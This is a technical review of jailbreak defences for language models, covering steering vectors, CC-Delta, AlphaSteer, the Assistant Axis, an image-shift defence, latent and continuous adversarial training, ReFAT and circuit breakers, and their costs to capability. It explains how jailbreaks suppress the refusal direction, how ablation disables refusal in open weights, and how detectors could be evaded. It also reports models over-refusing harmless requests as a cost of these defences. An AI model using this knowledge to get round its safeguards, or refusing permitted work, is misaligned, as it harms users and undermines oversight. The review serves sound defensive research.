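Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and this can change how often jailbreaks succeed. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, alone and with two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On the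 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, steering toward self-awareness raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%.

A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering toward it affected jailbreak success. For instance, steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made jailbreaks less successful. The cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. Under one of the two templates, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly steering affected attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen model. In the largest, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector.

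Vectors that opposed refusal also made the model decline fewer harmless requests, and vectors aligned with refusal made it decline more. Some of these traits must therefore share something with refusal, because general damage wouldn't raise or lower the refusal rate depending on the sign of the cosine.

Subtracting the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction reduced its average effect on jailbreaks by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The cosine may therefore reflect a wider overlap, for example with the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Later layers could also turn the rest of the vector into a change in refusal.

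*Steering Externalities* (2026) found a similar problem with vectors that make a model more compliant or make it answer in the JSON data format. The researchers derived these vectors from harmless data, but steering with them made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal and substantially increased jailbreak success.

These studies show that refusal overlaps with other aspects of a model's behaviour, but they do not show that it overlaps with mathematics or factual knowledge. Refusal may also be an unusually clear case. Across all pairs of its seven behaviours, *How Far Can You Steer?* found a correlation of only 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two behaviours' vectors and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other.

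### What a constant push can reveal

Amplifying a feature doesn't test whether the model needs it. A refusal signal could be completely separate from mathematical ability and still disrupt that ability when forced on during every calculation. Erasing the refusal direction can therefore do little damage to other abilities even when amplifying it does a lot.

Pushing in both directions would give more information. For weak pushes, write the change in a test score as

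change = a s − b s²

Reversing the push changes the sign of a s but not of −b s², so half the difference between the effects of +s and −s is a s, and their average is −b s². If a is clearly different from zero, the direction systematically helps or hurts the model on that test, as in the weak pushes that Yang and colleagues reversed. The −b s² term includes general damage, but it may also be larger for directions that later layers use heavily.

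Researchers could judge whether a refusal feature is unusually damaging by comparing both terms with those for many other SAE features, each pushed equally hard. Joad and colleagues used randomly chosen SAE features as a control when testing which features steer refusal. Using the same control for test scores would replace O'Brien and colleagues' single philosophy feature with a representative sample.

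## Can an intervention be made selective enough to cost little?

Pushing a model strongly and constantly toward refusal makes it worse at mathematics and knowledge tests. A more selective edit could shift only the features that jailbreaks alter, act only when an activation leaves its usual range, or leave harmless prompts alone. Some such edits barely lower scores on standard tests. That could mean the model can perform well without what the edit changes, or only that the edit rarely changes anything on the prompts in those tests.

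### Shifting the features that jailbreaks change

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusal features in a single refused answer. CC-Delta, the defence that Assogba and colleagues developed, instead compares the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it:

1. Find the request's tokens inside the jailbreak prompt.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to measure each feature's average strength over those tokens, both in the jailbreak and in the plain request.
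3. Subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one, and average this difference over all pairs of prompts. Call the result Δ_f for feature f.
4. Discard features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the prompts.
5. Keep features whose median difference is reliably above or below zero, using a statistical test corrected for the tens of thousands of features examined.
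6. Rank the remaining features by the size of the median difference relative to its spread, and keep the top n.

While the model runs, CC-Delta adds α Δ_f to the strength of each chosen feature. An autoencoder converts features back into activations by a linear formula, so the edit amounts to adding one fixed vector:

h′ = h + α Σ Δ_f d_f, summed over the chosen features

Here d_f is the direction of feature f. CC-Delta therefore still applies the same shift to harmful and harmless prompts, and only the direction of that shift is selective.

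Assogba and colleagues chose the features using five jailbreaks that wrap the request in a template. They then tested four models on 12 attacks, seven of which they had not used to choose the features. They separately tested a thirteenth attack that adapts to the model's answers. The table shows the safest setting that lowered no utility score by more than 10 points. Safety is 100 minus the average harmfulness score of the answers to the 12 attacks.

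| Model | Safety, before and after | IFEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 | 56.8 → 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 | 72.3 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 | 68.2 → 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 | 74.3 → 73.7 |

The choice of features made a large difference. Under the same limit, a vector computed from the activations without an autoencoder didn't improve Llama's safety. Leaving out either the token matching or the statistical filter gave a worse trade-off on Llama, and leaving out both made the model safe but nearly useless. Strong protection often took tens to hundreds of features, which may be one reason O'Brien and colleagues' single features did so much damage.

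At the strongest setting, MMLU fell by 31 points on Gemma 2 9B but by no more than 5 on the other three models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, however, so it can miss severe damage to a model's writing. On Qwen, MMLU fell by less than a point and safety reached 99.2, but much of that safety came from unreadable answers. The fluency of Qwen's answers to harmful requests, as rated by another model, fell from 99.8 to 6.1 out of 100, and IFEval fell to 30.0.

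### Is instruction following the shared ability?

Across the four models, scores on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell roughly linearly as safety rose. This is the most direct evidence so far about which useful ability shares directions with the behaviour that jailbreaks exploit, because the features came from jailbreaks and the edit applies to every prompt, not just those a detector flags as attacks, so the scores include any harm it does on ordinary prompts.

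The overlap makes sense because a template jailbreak consists largely of instructions, such as to adopt a persona or answer in a certain format. *Jailbroken* had argued that such prompts make instruction following conflict with refusal. CC-Delta pushes the request's activations toward what they would be without those instructions. If it has a similar effect on ordinary prompts, the model may also give less weight to instructions such as a word limit.

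We can't tell from the features whether this is what happens. In Llama, all of the top 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 were never active there. This fits Swain and Dutta's finding that jailbreaks suppress features. But the features' automatically generated descriptions have little to do with instructions. The top feature seems to respond to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, and another to text about musicians.

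Over-refusal is unlikely to explain the drop in IFEval scores, because compliance on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that models often refuse, fell more slowly. General damage to the model is harder to rule out. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise constraints, so its scores might be the first to fall under any disturbance. Pushing randomly chosen features equally hard would show how much of the loss is specific to jailbreak features.

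Two of the comparison methods made at least one model safer with little loss in instruction following. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly to each prompt raised safety by 6 to 11 points and lowered IFEval by at most half a point. On Llama, the reminder scored higher on both measures than the CC-Delta setting in the table. Latent adversarial training raised Qwen's safety by 26 points and lowered its IFEval by only 4, but it lowered Llama's IFEval by 67. CC-Delta therefore seems to change some of what instruction following relies on, but other methods can make some models more resistant to jailbreaks while leaving instruction following mostly intact.

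### Holding a model near its usual character

Lu and colleagues limited the range of activations along a direction instead of shifting them. To find this direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, they had each model answer the same questions both as itself and in 275 roles, from editor to ghost. The axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average activation across the roles. At each chosen layer, a one-sided clamp raises the projection onto this axis to a minimum value τ whenever it falls below τ.

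The threshold τ is the 25th percentile of the projections in a large sample of responses, which is close to the average for the default assistant. The edit therefore probably acts on many tokens in ordinary answers too. If so, the unchanged scores of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks are some evidence that the edit does little harm when it acts.

The benchmarks were a harder version of MMLU, IFEval, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. IFEval scores held up here, unlike under CC-Delta, but the attacks were narrower, all asking the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Such attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the study's three models, so cutting that rate by nearly 60% would still leave at least a quarter of them working.

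Most of these benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring lost capability. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks, technical questions and practical explanations keep a model near its default character even without the edit. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice, emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature move it away. Enforcing a minimum value should therefore do the most damage to fiction, poetry and role-play, which the four benchmarks omit. For example, a novelist who wants a bitter narrator needs the kind of departure that the edit prevents.

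The axis doesn't measure harm directly either. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant, though models playing a demon answer harmful questions more often. Across roles in one experiment, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was only 0.39 to 0.52, so the edit restricts harmless characters along with dangerous ones. Some role-play survives. In one conversation, the edited Qwen model agreed to play a broker of inside information but refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Nobody has yet measured how much worse the edited models are at fiction.

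### Leaving harmless prompts alone

Another approach is to make the size of the edit depend on the prompt. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the constant refusal vector with a matrix Δ that multiplies the activation:

h′ = h + λ Δ h

The goal is a matrix Δ for which Δh is zero when the activation h comes from a harmless prompt and equals a refusal vector r when h comes from a malicious one. Let the columns of H be activations from harmless prompts. Then ΔH = 0 if the rows of Δ lie in the left null space of H, which is the set of directions orthogonal to all of those activations.

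To find directions in which harmless activations have only small components, Sheng and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and kept those with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U. The projection P = UUᵀ removes any component outside these directions, so any matrix of the form Δ = MP has little effect on harmless activations. They then fitted M by regularised least squares to make Δh close to r on 2,000 malicious prompts.

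The constraint is only approximate in practice, because Sheng and colleagues typically treated the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the edit can then respond to about 2,460 directions, including some along which harmless activations vary a little.

Because every malicious prompt has the same target r, the least-squares solution takes the simple form Δ = r wᵀ for some vector w. The edit becomes

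h′ = h + λ (w·h) r

The number w·h is near 0 for harmless prompts and near 1 for malicious ones, so AlphaSteer is a refusal vector whose strength depends on a linear attack detector.

Sheng and colleagues tested the refusal vector both with and without the detector, so the results can be compared directly. They measured utility as the average score on XSTest, AlpacaEval and two sets of mathematics problems.

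| Model | Attacks refused: no defence, constant vector, AlphaSteer | Utility: no defence, constant vector, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0%, 100%, 91.9% | 67.1, 29.1, 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6%, 100%, 97.3% | 77.6, 19.7, 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7%, 99.4%, 98.2% | 63.8, 2.4, 62.4 |

The constant vector reduced utility by 38 to 61 points, while AlphaSteer reduced it by less than 2. Both push toward the same r, so the smaller loss comes from w.

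Sheng and colleagues built P from prompts that resemble the utility tests, including general instructions and problems from the training set of one of the mathematics tests. The two sets don't overlap, but their similarity probably favours the method. A harmless prompt of a kind not used to build P, perhaps in another language, could have a larger component in the directions that w reads, and the edit would then push the model toward refusing it.

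Conditional steering can harm useful capability when its detector fails on unfamiliar prompts. CAST, an earlier method, adds a refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to a stored pattern for harmful prompts. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, all three models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems with CAST switched on. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAST's trigger flagged many harmless mathematics questions on Llama 3.1 8B. Another trigger, based on similarity to typical harmful and harmless prompts, missed many harmful ones.

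Kwon and colleagues' own trigger averages the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction over all layers, and steers whenever the average is positive. It separated mathematics questions from harmful requests more consistently than the other two. However, many jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal, so a trigger that depends on this signal could miss them even if it catches plainly worded harmful requests.

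### Subtracting what an image adds

Models that accept images offer a way to isolate the effect of an attack, because researchers can run the same text with and without the picture. Adding a blank image to harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers from the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 percentage points. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, developed a defence that subtracts only part of the change an image causes. (This Wei wrote neither of the earlier papers by a Wei.)

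Their jailbreak direction d is a unit vector pointing from the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused to the average for those it answered. For a new prompt, they measure how far the image moves the activation along d:

s = (h_with − h_without)·d

Here h_with and h_without are the activations with and without the image. If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole change, the defence subtracts it:

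h′ = h_with − s d

This edit deletes only the image's contribution to the component along d and keeps the rest of the visual information, whereas ablation would delete the entire component, including the part due to the text. That restriction seems to matter. CMRM, a cruder method, subtracts the whole shift that a blank image causes for each prompt, not just the part related to jailbreaks. It lowered LLaVA's accuracy on school science questions from 64.0% to 45.2%.

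Wei and colleagues also varied the threshold. At zero, the defence edits every prompt whose image moves the activation even slightly toward the jailbreak state, so it does almost no detection. The table gives results for harmful requests paired with related pictures and printed keywords, and for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers: no defence, threshold 0.2, threshold 0 | ScienceQA accuracy: no defence, threshold 0.2, threshold 0 |
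|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9%, 12.4%, 11.4% | 64.0%, 64.0%, 59.3% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7%, 2.1%, 2.0% | 62.7%, 62.7%, 62.2% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7%, 6.1%, 5.8% | 81.4%, 81.4%, 77.3% |

At a threshold of 0.2, accuracy did not change, probably because the defence left nearly all the science questions unaltered. At a threshold of zero, two of the three models lost 4 to 5 points. According to the formula, the defence should affect only questions that include an image, which are 2,017 of the 4,241. If so, LLaVA lost about 10 points on those questions. The image's contribution along d therefore carries some useful information, at least in the two models that lost accuracy.

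The direction d is clearly relevant to jailbreaks. Subtracting an equally large component along a random direction left the rate of harmful answers almost unchanged, at 84.2%. Pushing refused requests along d turned 68% to 80% of the refusals into harmful answers, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

### Detecting an attack is not removing a weakness

If a defence edits a share q of harmless prompts, and each edit costs c points on average, the overall loss is

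loss = q c

If an edit lowers the score by 40 points when it acts, but acts on only 1% of harmless prompts, the average score on harmless prompts falls by just 0.4 points. A small overall loss can therefore come from a good detector, a mild edit or both. Only c, the loss when the edit acts, shows how much useful capability the edit disturbs.

AlphaSteer preserves utility mainly by having a small q. Its constant refusal vector does great damage when applied to every prompt, but its detector seldom applies it to harmless ones. AlphaSteer does not remove the direction that an attacker exploits, so if an attack gets past the detector, the model is as vulnerable as before. Its high utility therefore shows that a linear detector can separate these attacks from these harmless prompts, but not that the model would remain useful without the exploited direction.

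Lowering the image defence's threshold to zero gives a better estimate of c, because the edit then applies to many more harmless prompts. CC-Delta edits every prompt, so its IFEval loss directly measures the capability lost to the edit. Both measurements come from frozen models, which might recover some of that capability with retraining.

A detector outside the model can preserve utility just as well. Assogba and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text without changing the model that answers. When it screened the prompts, safety on the 12 attacks rose to between 79 and 84, compared with 63 to 74 for CC-Delta at the 10-point limit. The comparison favors the filter because the utility scores did not account for harmless prompts that it might block. CC-Delta could reach higher safety than the filter, but with a greater loss of utility.

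Detection can also concentrate the losses on the few users whose legitimate requests resemble attacks, and they may lose far more than average. AlphaSteer's largest loss on Gemma was on XSTest, whose harmless questions sound dangerous. Compliance fell from 82.0% to 79.2%, while accuracy on school mathematics did not change.

### Attackers who adapt, and larger models

Most of these results come from attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defences and showed how misleading such results can be. Assogba and colleagues went further by using PAIR, in which another model rewrites a request up to 20 times based on the target model's answers. The table shows how much safety CC-Delta could provide against PAIR when no utility score could fall by more than a set number of points.

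| Model | No defence | Loss up to 10 points | Loss up to 25 points | Loss up to 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 92.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 89.4 |

When the intervention reduced utility only slightly, PAIR still got mostly harmful answers from all four models. The moderation service did somewhat better, with safety scores of 36 to 39 when it screened prompts, but it also missed most of the attacks. PAIR does not use the model's internal activations, so an attacker who can might succeed more often.

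With AlphaSteer, the three models in its main tests refused 88% to 98% of the PAIR prompts, though these tests used different requests and a different judge. They did not include an attack designed to keep w·h low. A single linear detector is an obvious target for such an attack, which would need only a prompt that looks harmless along w. Lu and colleagues' main experiments also did not include an attack designed to get around their minimum value. An attack that does not change the model's character might avoid the edit without being designed to.

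Wei and colleagues tested an attacker with full knowledge of their defence. On 100 harmful requests to LLaVA, an image designed for the undefended model succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 12% with it. Images designed to evade the defence succeeded at most 14% of the time. This is a good sign, but the search for such images may have been weak. One of its three settings produced a success rate of only 6%, although an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as the 12% achieved without that knowledge. The defence also can't stop text-only jailbreaks, because it works by comparing the prompt with and without its image.

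The largest models tested had 9 billion parameters for CC-Delta and AlphaSteer, 19 billion for the image defence and 70 billion for the Assistant Axis. Evidence on whether larger models are harder to protect is mixed. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta raised safety against PAIR by 46 points on Gemma 2 2B but only 15 on Gemma 2 9B. AlphaSteer protected two small Llama 3.2 models about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model refused 100% of PAIR prompts, and the 3-billion-parameter model refused 99%.

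Reasoning models may be even harder to edit without losing capability. An edit applied at every token would affect every step of a long chain of reasoning, where small errors have more chances to accumulate than in the short answers most of these benchmarks require. Sheng and colleagues list reasoning models as untested, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's thinking mode.

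## Can training remove the weakness at lower cost?

A fixed edit has to work with the network as it is, whereas training can change the network around the edit. In the earlier worked example, a useful direction w had a cosine of 0.8 with an exploitable direction v, and ablating v left only 36% of the useful signal. Training could instead make the network write and read the useful feature along a new direction w′, perpendicular to v. With h = a w′ + b v, the reading is

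w′·h = a

An attacker can no longer change the reading by raising b, and ablating v removes no useful capability. But if the layer has no room for w′, w′ would overlap with other features, and the network might have to drop some of them, as the adversarially trained toy networks did.

### When adversarial training improved accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but it made some early language models more accurate. FreeLB and ALUM, two methods from 2020, added small perturbations to a model's word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and trained the model to give the same answer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) cites several such methods that improved the performance of models like BERT, which mostly classify text rather than generate it.

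One likely reason is that text consists of discrete tokens. Small differences in pixel values carry some information about a photograph's label, so a classifier that ignores them loses accuracy. A token always has the same embedding, so in ordinary use the model never receives the points just around it as input. The model can treat those points as that token without losing information, as long as they lie closer to its embedding than to any other. Xhonneux and colleagues used perturbations of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the distance between two of them would be about 1.4 times their length. Embeddings of similar words are closer together than that, but there is probably still some room between them for perturbations of this size.

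The amount of data may also matter. Developers often fine-tuned BERT on small labelled datasets, and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve even image classifiers when training data is scarce.

Adversarial training is harder for chat models. FreeLB trains a model to keep its answer under perturbation, but a defence against jailbreaks must also train it to refuse, and the refusals can spread to harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings and found a clear trade-off. The versions ranged from one that was robust but useless to one that scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU but was less robust.

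### What the main methods train for

Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal and z a harmful answer. Continuous adversarial training, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, searches for the perturbation δ of the token embeddings that makes z most likely, within a size limit. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(z | x + δ) − log p(y₀ | x₀)

Here x₀ is a harmless request and y₀ is a helpful answer to it. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under attack. Without the third term, the model may learn to refuse everything. A variant called CAPO leaves out the harmless examples and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

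Searching over embeddings takes much less computation than searching over text. R2D2, an earlier method that trained on adversarial suffixes it kept recomputing, needed about 300 times as much.

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. If f is the part of the model before the chosen layer and g the part after it, the attacked model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x)). In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) choose δ to make the desired answer as unlikely as possible, hoping to expose weaknesses for which the developer has no example inputs. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead choose δ to make a particular harmful answer likely. They perturb four layers at once, but only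 at the prompt tokens, and combine this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search for attacks with ablation. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak all reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction in three chat models. Restoring that component to its usual value for harmful requests stopped nearly all of these attacks. ReFAT therefore removes the component on some harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the refusal direction every four steps because training changes the activations.

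Yu and colleagues argue that this ablation approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. They tested this by comparing the refusal direction with 99 random directions, which is a weak test because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect on any particular behaviour. An optimised perturbation could do much more damage than ablating the refusal direction.

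Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, involve no attack during training. They change how the model represents harmful text as it writes it. Let r(x) be the original model's activation on a text x and r′(x) the retrained model's activation. For harmful text x₁ and harmless text x₀, training reduces

loss = c₁ max(0, cos(r(x₁), r′(x₁))) + c₀ ‖r(x₀) − r′(x₀)‖

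The first term falls to zero once the new activation on harmful text is perpendicular to the old one. The second term penalizes changes to activations on harmless text. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Unlike ablation, which removes one direction on every input, this method moves the whole activation away from its original direction, but only on harmful text.

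### What the developers reported

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B before and after training. The row for continuous adversarial training gives results from Yu and colleagues, who tested it alongside their own method. MT-Bench is a test in which another model grades conversations out of 10.

| Method and tester | Success of suffix attacks | Success of PAIR | Knowledge | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
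|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% | 63.8% → 61.3% | 8.4 → 8.3 | 0% → 0.2% |
| Continuous adversarial training, Yu and colleagues | 27.1% → 11.8% | 29.9% → 16.1% | 65.9% → 65.0% | 7.2 → 6.9 | 2.8% → 3.4% |
| ReFAT, Yu and colleagues | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 65.9% → 65.2% | 7.2 → 7.0 | 2.8% → 2.4% |
| Circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues | 44.5% → 2.5% | 18.7% → 7.5% | 68.8% → 68.3% | 8.1 → 8.0 | 2.2% → 6.2% |

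The knowledge score is MMLU, except for circuit breakers, where it is the average of six tests, including MMLU. The teams used different requests and judges, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

All four methods seem to reduce capability only slightly by these measures, and Yu and colleagues' control suggests that most of ReFAT's small loss came from fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned the same model on the same requests and refusals without removing the refusal direction. Its MT-Bench score fell to 6.9 and its MMLU score to 65.0%, so it lost slightly more than the model trained with ReFAT, and it remained almost as easy to attack as the original. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, fine-tuning alone made some attacks much less successful, but the control again scored no higher than the ReFAT model on either test. Learning to refuse without the usual refusal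 direction therefore caused no further loss detectable on these tests.

However, some of the measurements may make the methods look better than they are. The training data for both ReFAT and circuit breakers included examples from XSTest, which are used to train a model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yu and colleagues then measured over-refusal on 100 other XSTest prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they could have missed refusals worded differently.

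Xhonneux and colleagues found that researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting tokens that mark a user's message in a chat, but test attacks with them. A model may therefore refuse almost everything in a chat and still score well on MMLU. The R2D2 model did well on standard tests but refused the request "Tell me a story". It had learned to refuse a style of request that was common in its training data. When asked more politely, it would tell a story, but it would also answer harmful requests.

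### What other teams found

Assogba and colleagues trained four models with circuit breakers and with latent adversarial training and tested them on the same 12 attacks as their own method, CC-Delta.

| Model | Safety: original, circuit breakers, latent training | IFEval: original, circuit breakers, latent training | MMLU: original, circuit breakers, latent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9, 83.2, 91.3 | 65.7, 46.3, 44.6 | 56.8, 56.5, 56.7 |
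| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2, 87.4, 99.3 | 81.1, 35.0, 25.7 | 72.3, 72.0, 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5, 74.3, 99.8 | 84.5, 85.3, 17.4 | 68.2, 68.4, 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3, 86.2, 79.5 | 80.2, 77.0, 76.5 | 74.3, 73.1, 72.7 |

Circuit breakers barely lowered MMLU scores, but they reduced instruction following by 19 points on one Gemma model and 46 on the other. On Llama, they did not reduce capability but gave little protection. The results were more encouraging on Qwen, where both training methods made the model much safer and reduced instruction following by less than 4 points. CC-Delta improved Qwen's safety by only 17 points and reduced instruction following by 7. Training can therefore work better than a fixed edit, but the same recipe may severely damage another model of similar size.

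Assogba and colleagues also rated the fluency of the models' answers to harmful requests. With circuit breakers, fluency fell below 4 out of 100 on every model except Llama. These scores are a poor measure of lost ability, because the method deliberately disrupts harmful answers and often produces nonsense in their place. The IFEval losses are more worrying because those instructions are harmless.

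*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) found that latent adversarial training lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.4% to 45.8%, while its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points. The share of harmless requests that Llama 2 7B answered fell from 78% to 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that Llama 2 still answered 96% of their own set of harmless requests after training. Continuous adversarial training did less damage in Le and colleagues' tests, lowering GSM8K accuracy from 75.4% to 67.7% on Llama 3 and from 24.4% to 22.4% on Llama 2.

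Differences in settings may explain some of these discrepancies, and teams with a rival method have less reason to tune someone else's carefully. But Yu and colleagues also found a larger loss in a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained and released themselves. It scored 0.7 points below the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a drop of 0.1 points on a single-turn version of the test.

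The protection can also be weaker than first reported. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-tested two circuit-breaker models with attacks on their input embeddings and raised the attack success rates from 9.6% and 15.7% to 100%. These attacks require access to the model's weights, so they matter most for openly released models.

### Newer methods

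Continuous perturbations are quick to compute, but there may be no prompt that produces them exactly. Real adversarial prompts avoid this problem but take much longer to find. *MixAT* (2025) trains on both and reports better robustness than earlier methods across a wide range of attacks.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how small the trained part can be. It freezes the network and trains only a correction to its activations within a few dimensions. The correction has 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Together with a way of generating attacks that takes less computation, it reduced the computation per training step by 29.6%, but robustness was moderately lower than when the whole network was trained.

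Where the correction was applied mattered a great deal. Correcting only the last token failed because attention carried the perturbation there from earlier tokens. Corrections near the end of the network also worked poorly. If the same is true of chat models, a defender can't leave the repair until the model's final decision about whether to refuse. However, He and colleagues tested language models that classify text, so their results don't show how the correction would affect conversation or reasoning.

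A third approach trains the model without harmful examples. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". They perturbed the model's activations to make it agree with each statement and trained it to disagree anyway. The training took minutes on a single graphics processor. On Qwen3 8B, the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak fell to nearly zero, while scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA changed little.

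Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker safety training, improved less. Suffix attacks' success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but PAIR still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 73%. The model's MMLU score stayed at 61%, while its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 59%.

Training a model to disagree could make it more reluctant to answer. Merzouk and colleagues tested this with 1,000 harmless prompts that many models refuse. The original Qwen model refused 53% of them, the personality-trained model 66%, and a model with latent adversarial training 99%. They had stopped the latent training before scores on the standard tests began to fall, so a model can keep those scores while refusing nearly all of these prompts. With Le and colleagues' earlier version of the personality method, the refusal rate on the same prompts was 97.3%, compared with 99.6% for latent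 adversarial training. The later result of 66% is much better, but it comes from one model.

The choice of training statements also affected how much capability the model lost. Training on unrelated traits, or on statements with shuffled answers, could eventually make attacks fail too, but scores on a short version of MMLU dropped severely. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of general damage. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with bad traits constrains only a narrow direction in activation space, while agreeing with good ones interferes with directions that other abilities depend on. They say this interpretation still needs to be tested inside the network.

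### Removed, moved or hidden?

When attacks stop working after training, the weakness may be gone. It may also have moved to another direction, or still be there but out of reach of the attacks in the test. Pushing the trained model's activations directly would help to distinguish these cases:

| State of the weakness | Pushes along the old direction | Pushes along directions found afresh in the trained model |
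|---|---|---|
| Removed | Fail | Fail |
| Moved | Fail | Succeed |
| Hidden | Succeed | Succeed |

The pushes need a size limit, because a large enough one would probably break any model. Schwinn and Geisler's attack had no limit and also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. This result shows that the original robustness claim was wrong, but it doesn't show whether circuit breakers help against smaller pushes.

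Yu and colleagues ran part of this test by ablating the refusal direction after training.

| Llama 3 8B after | Success of suffix attacks | Success of ablating the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.1% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 50.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 45.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 11.8% | 36.5% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 10.4% |

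Latent adversarial training cut the success of suffix attacks by two thirds, but ablation still worked almost as well as before. Refusal still depended heavily on one direction, which the training had mainly made harder to reach with a prompt. That may be enough protection for a company that keeps its weights private, but anyone who can edit the weights of a released model can still disable refusal.

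ReFAT made refusal much less dependent on that direction, as its training objective required. But some of the weakness seems to have moved, because many of the suffixes that still worked made the model answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from a narrower range of instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. Running Wollschläger and colleagues' search for several refusal directions on a ReFAT model would be a good next test, because it might find new directions that control refusal.

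Circuit breakers probably work more like an internal alarm. Zou and colleagues compared them with a small classifier that reads the original model's activations and stops the answer when it detects harm. At similar over-refusal rates, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks weren't designed to evade the classifier, so the comparison may favour it. Still, the classifier provided most of the benefit without changing the model's computation. Protection also depended on whether the training data covered similar kinds of harm, as one would expect of an alarm.

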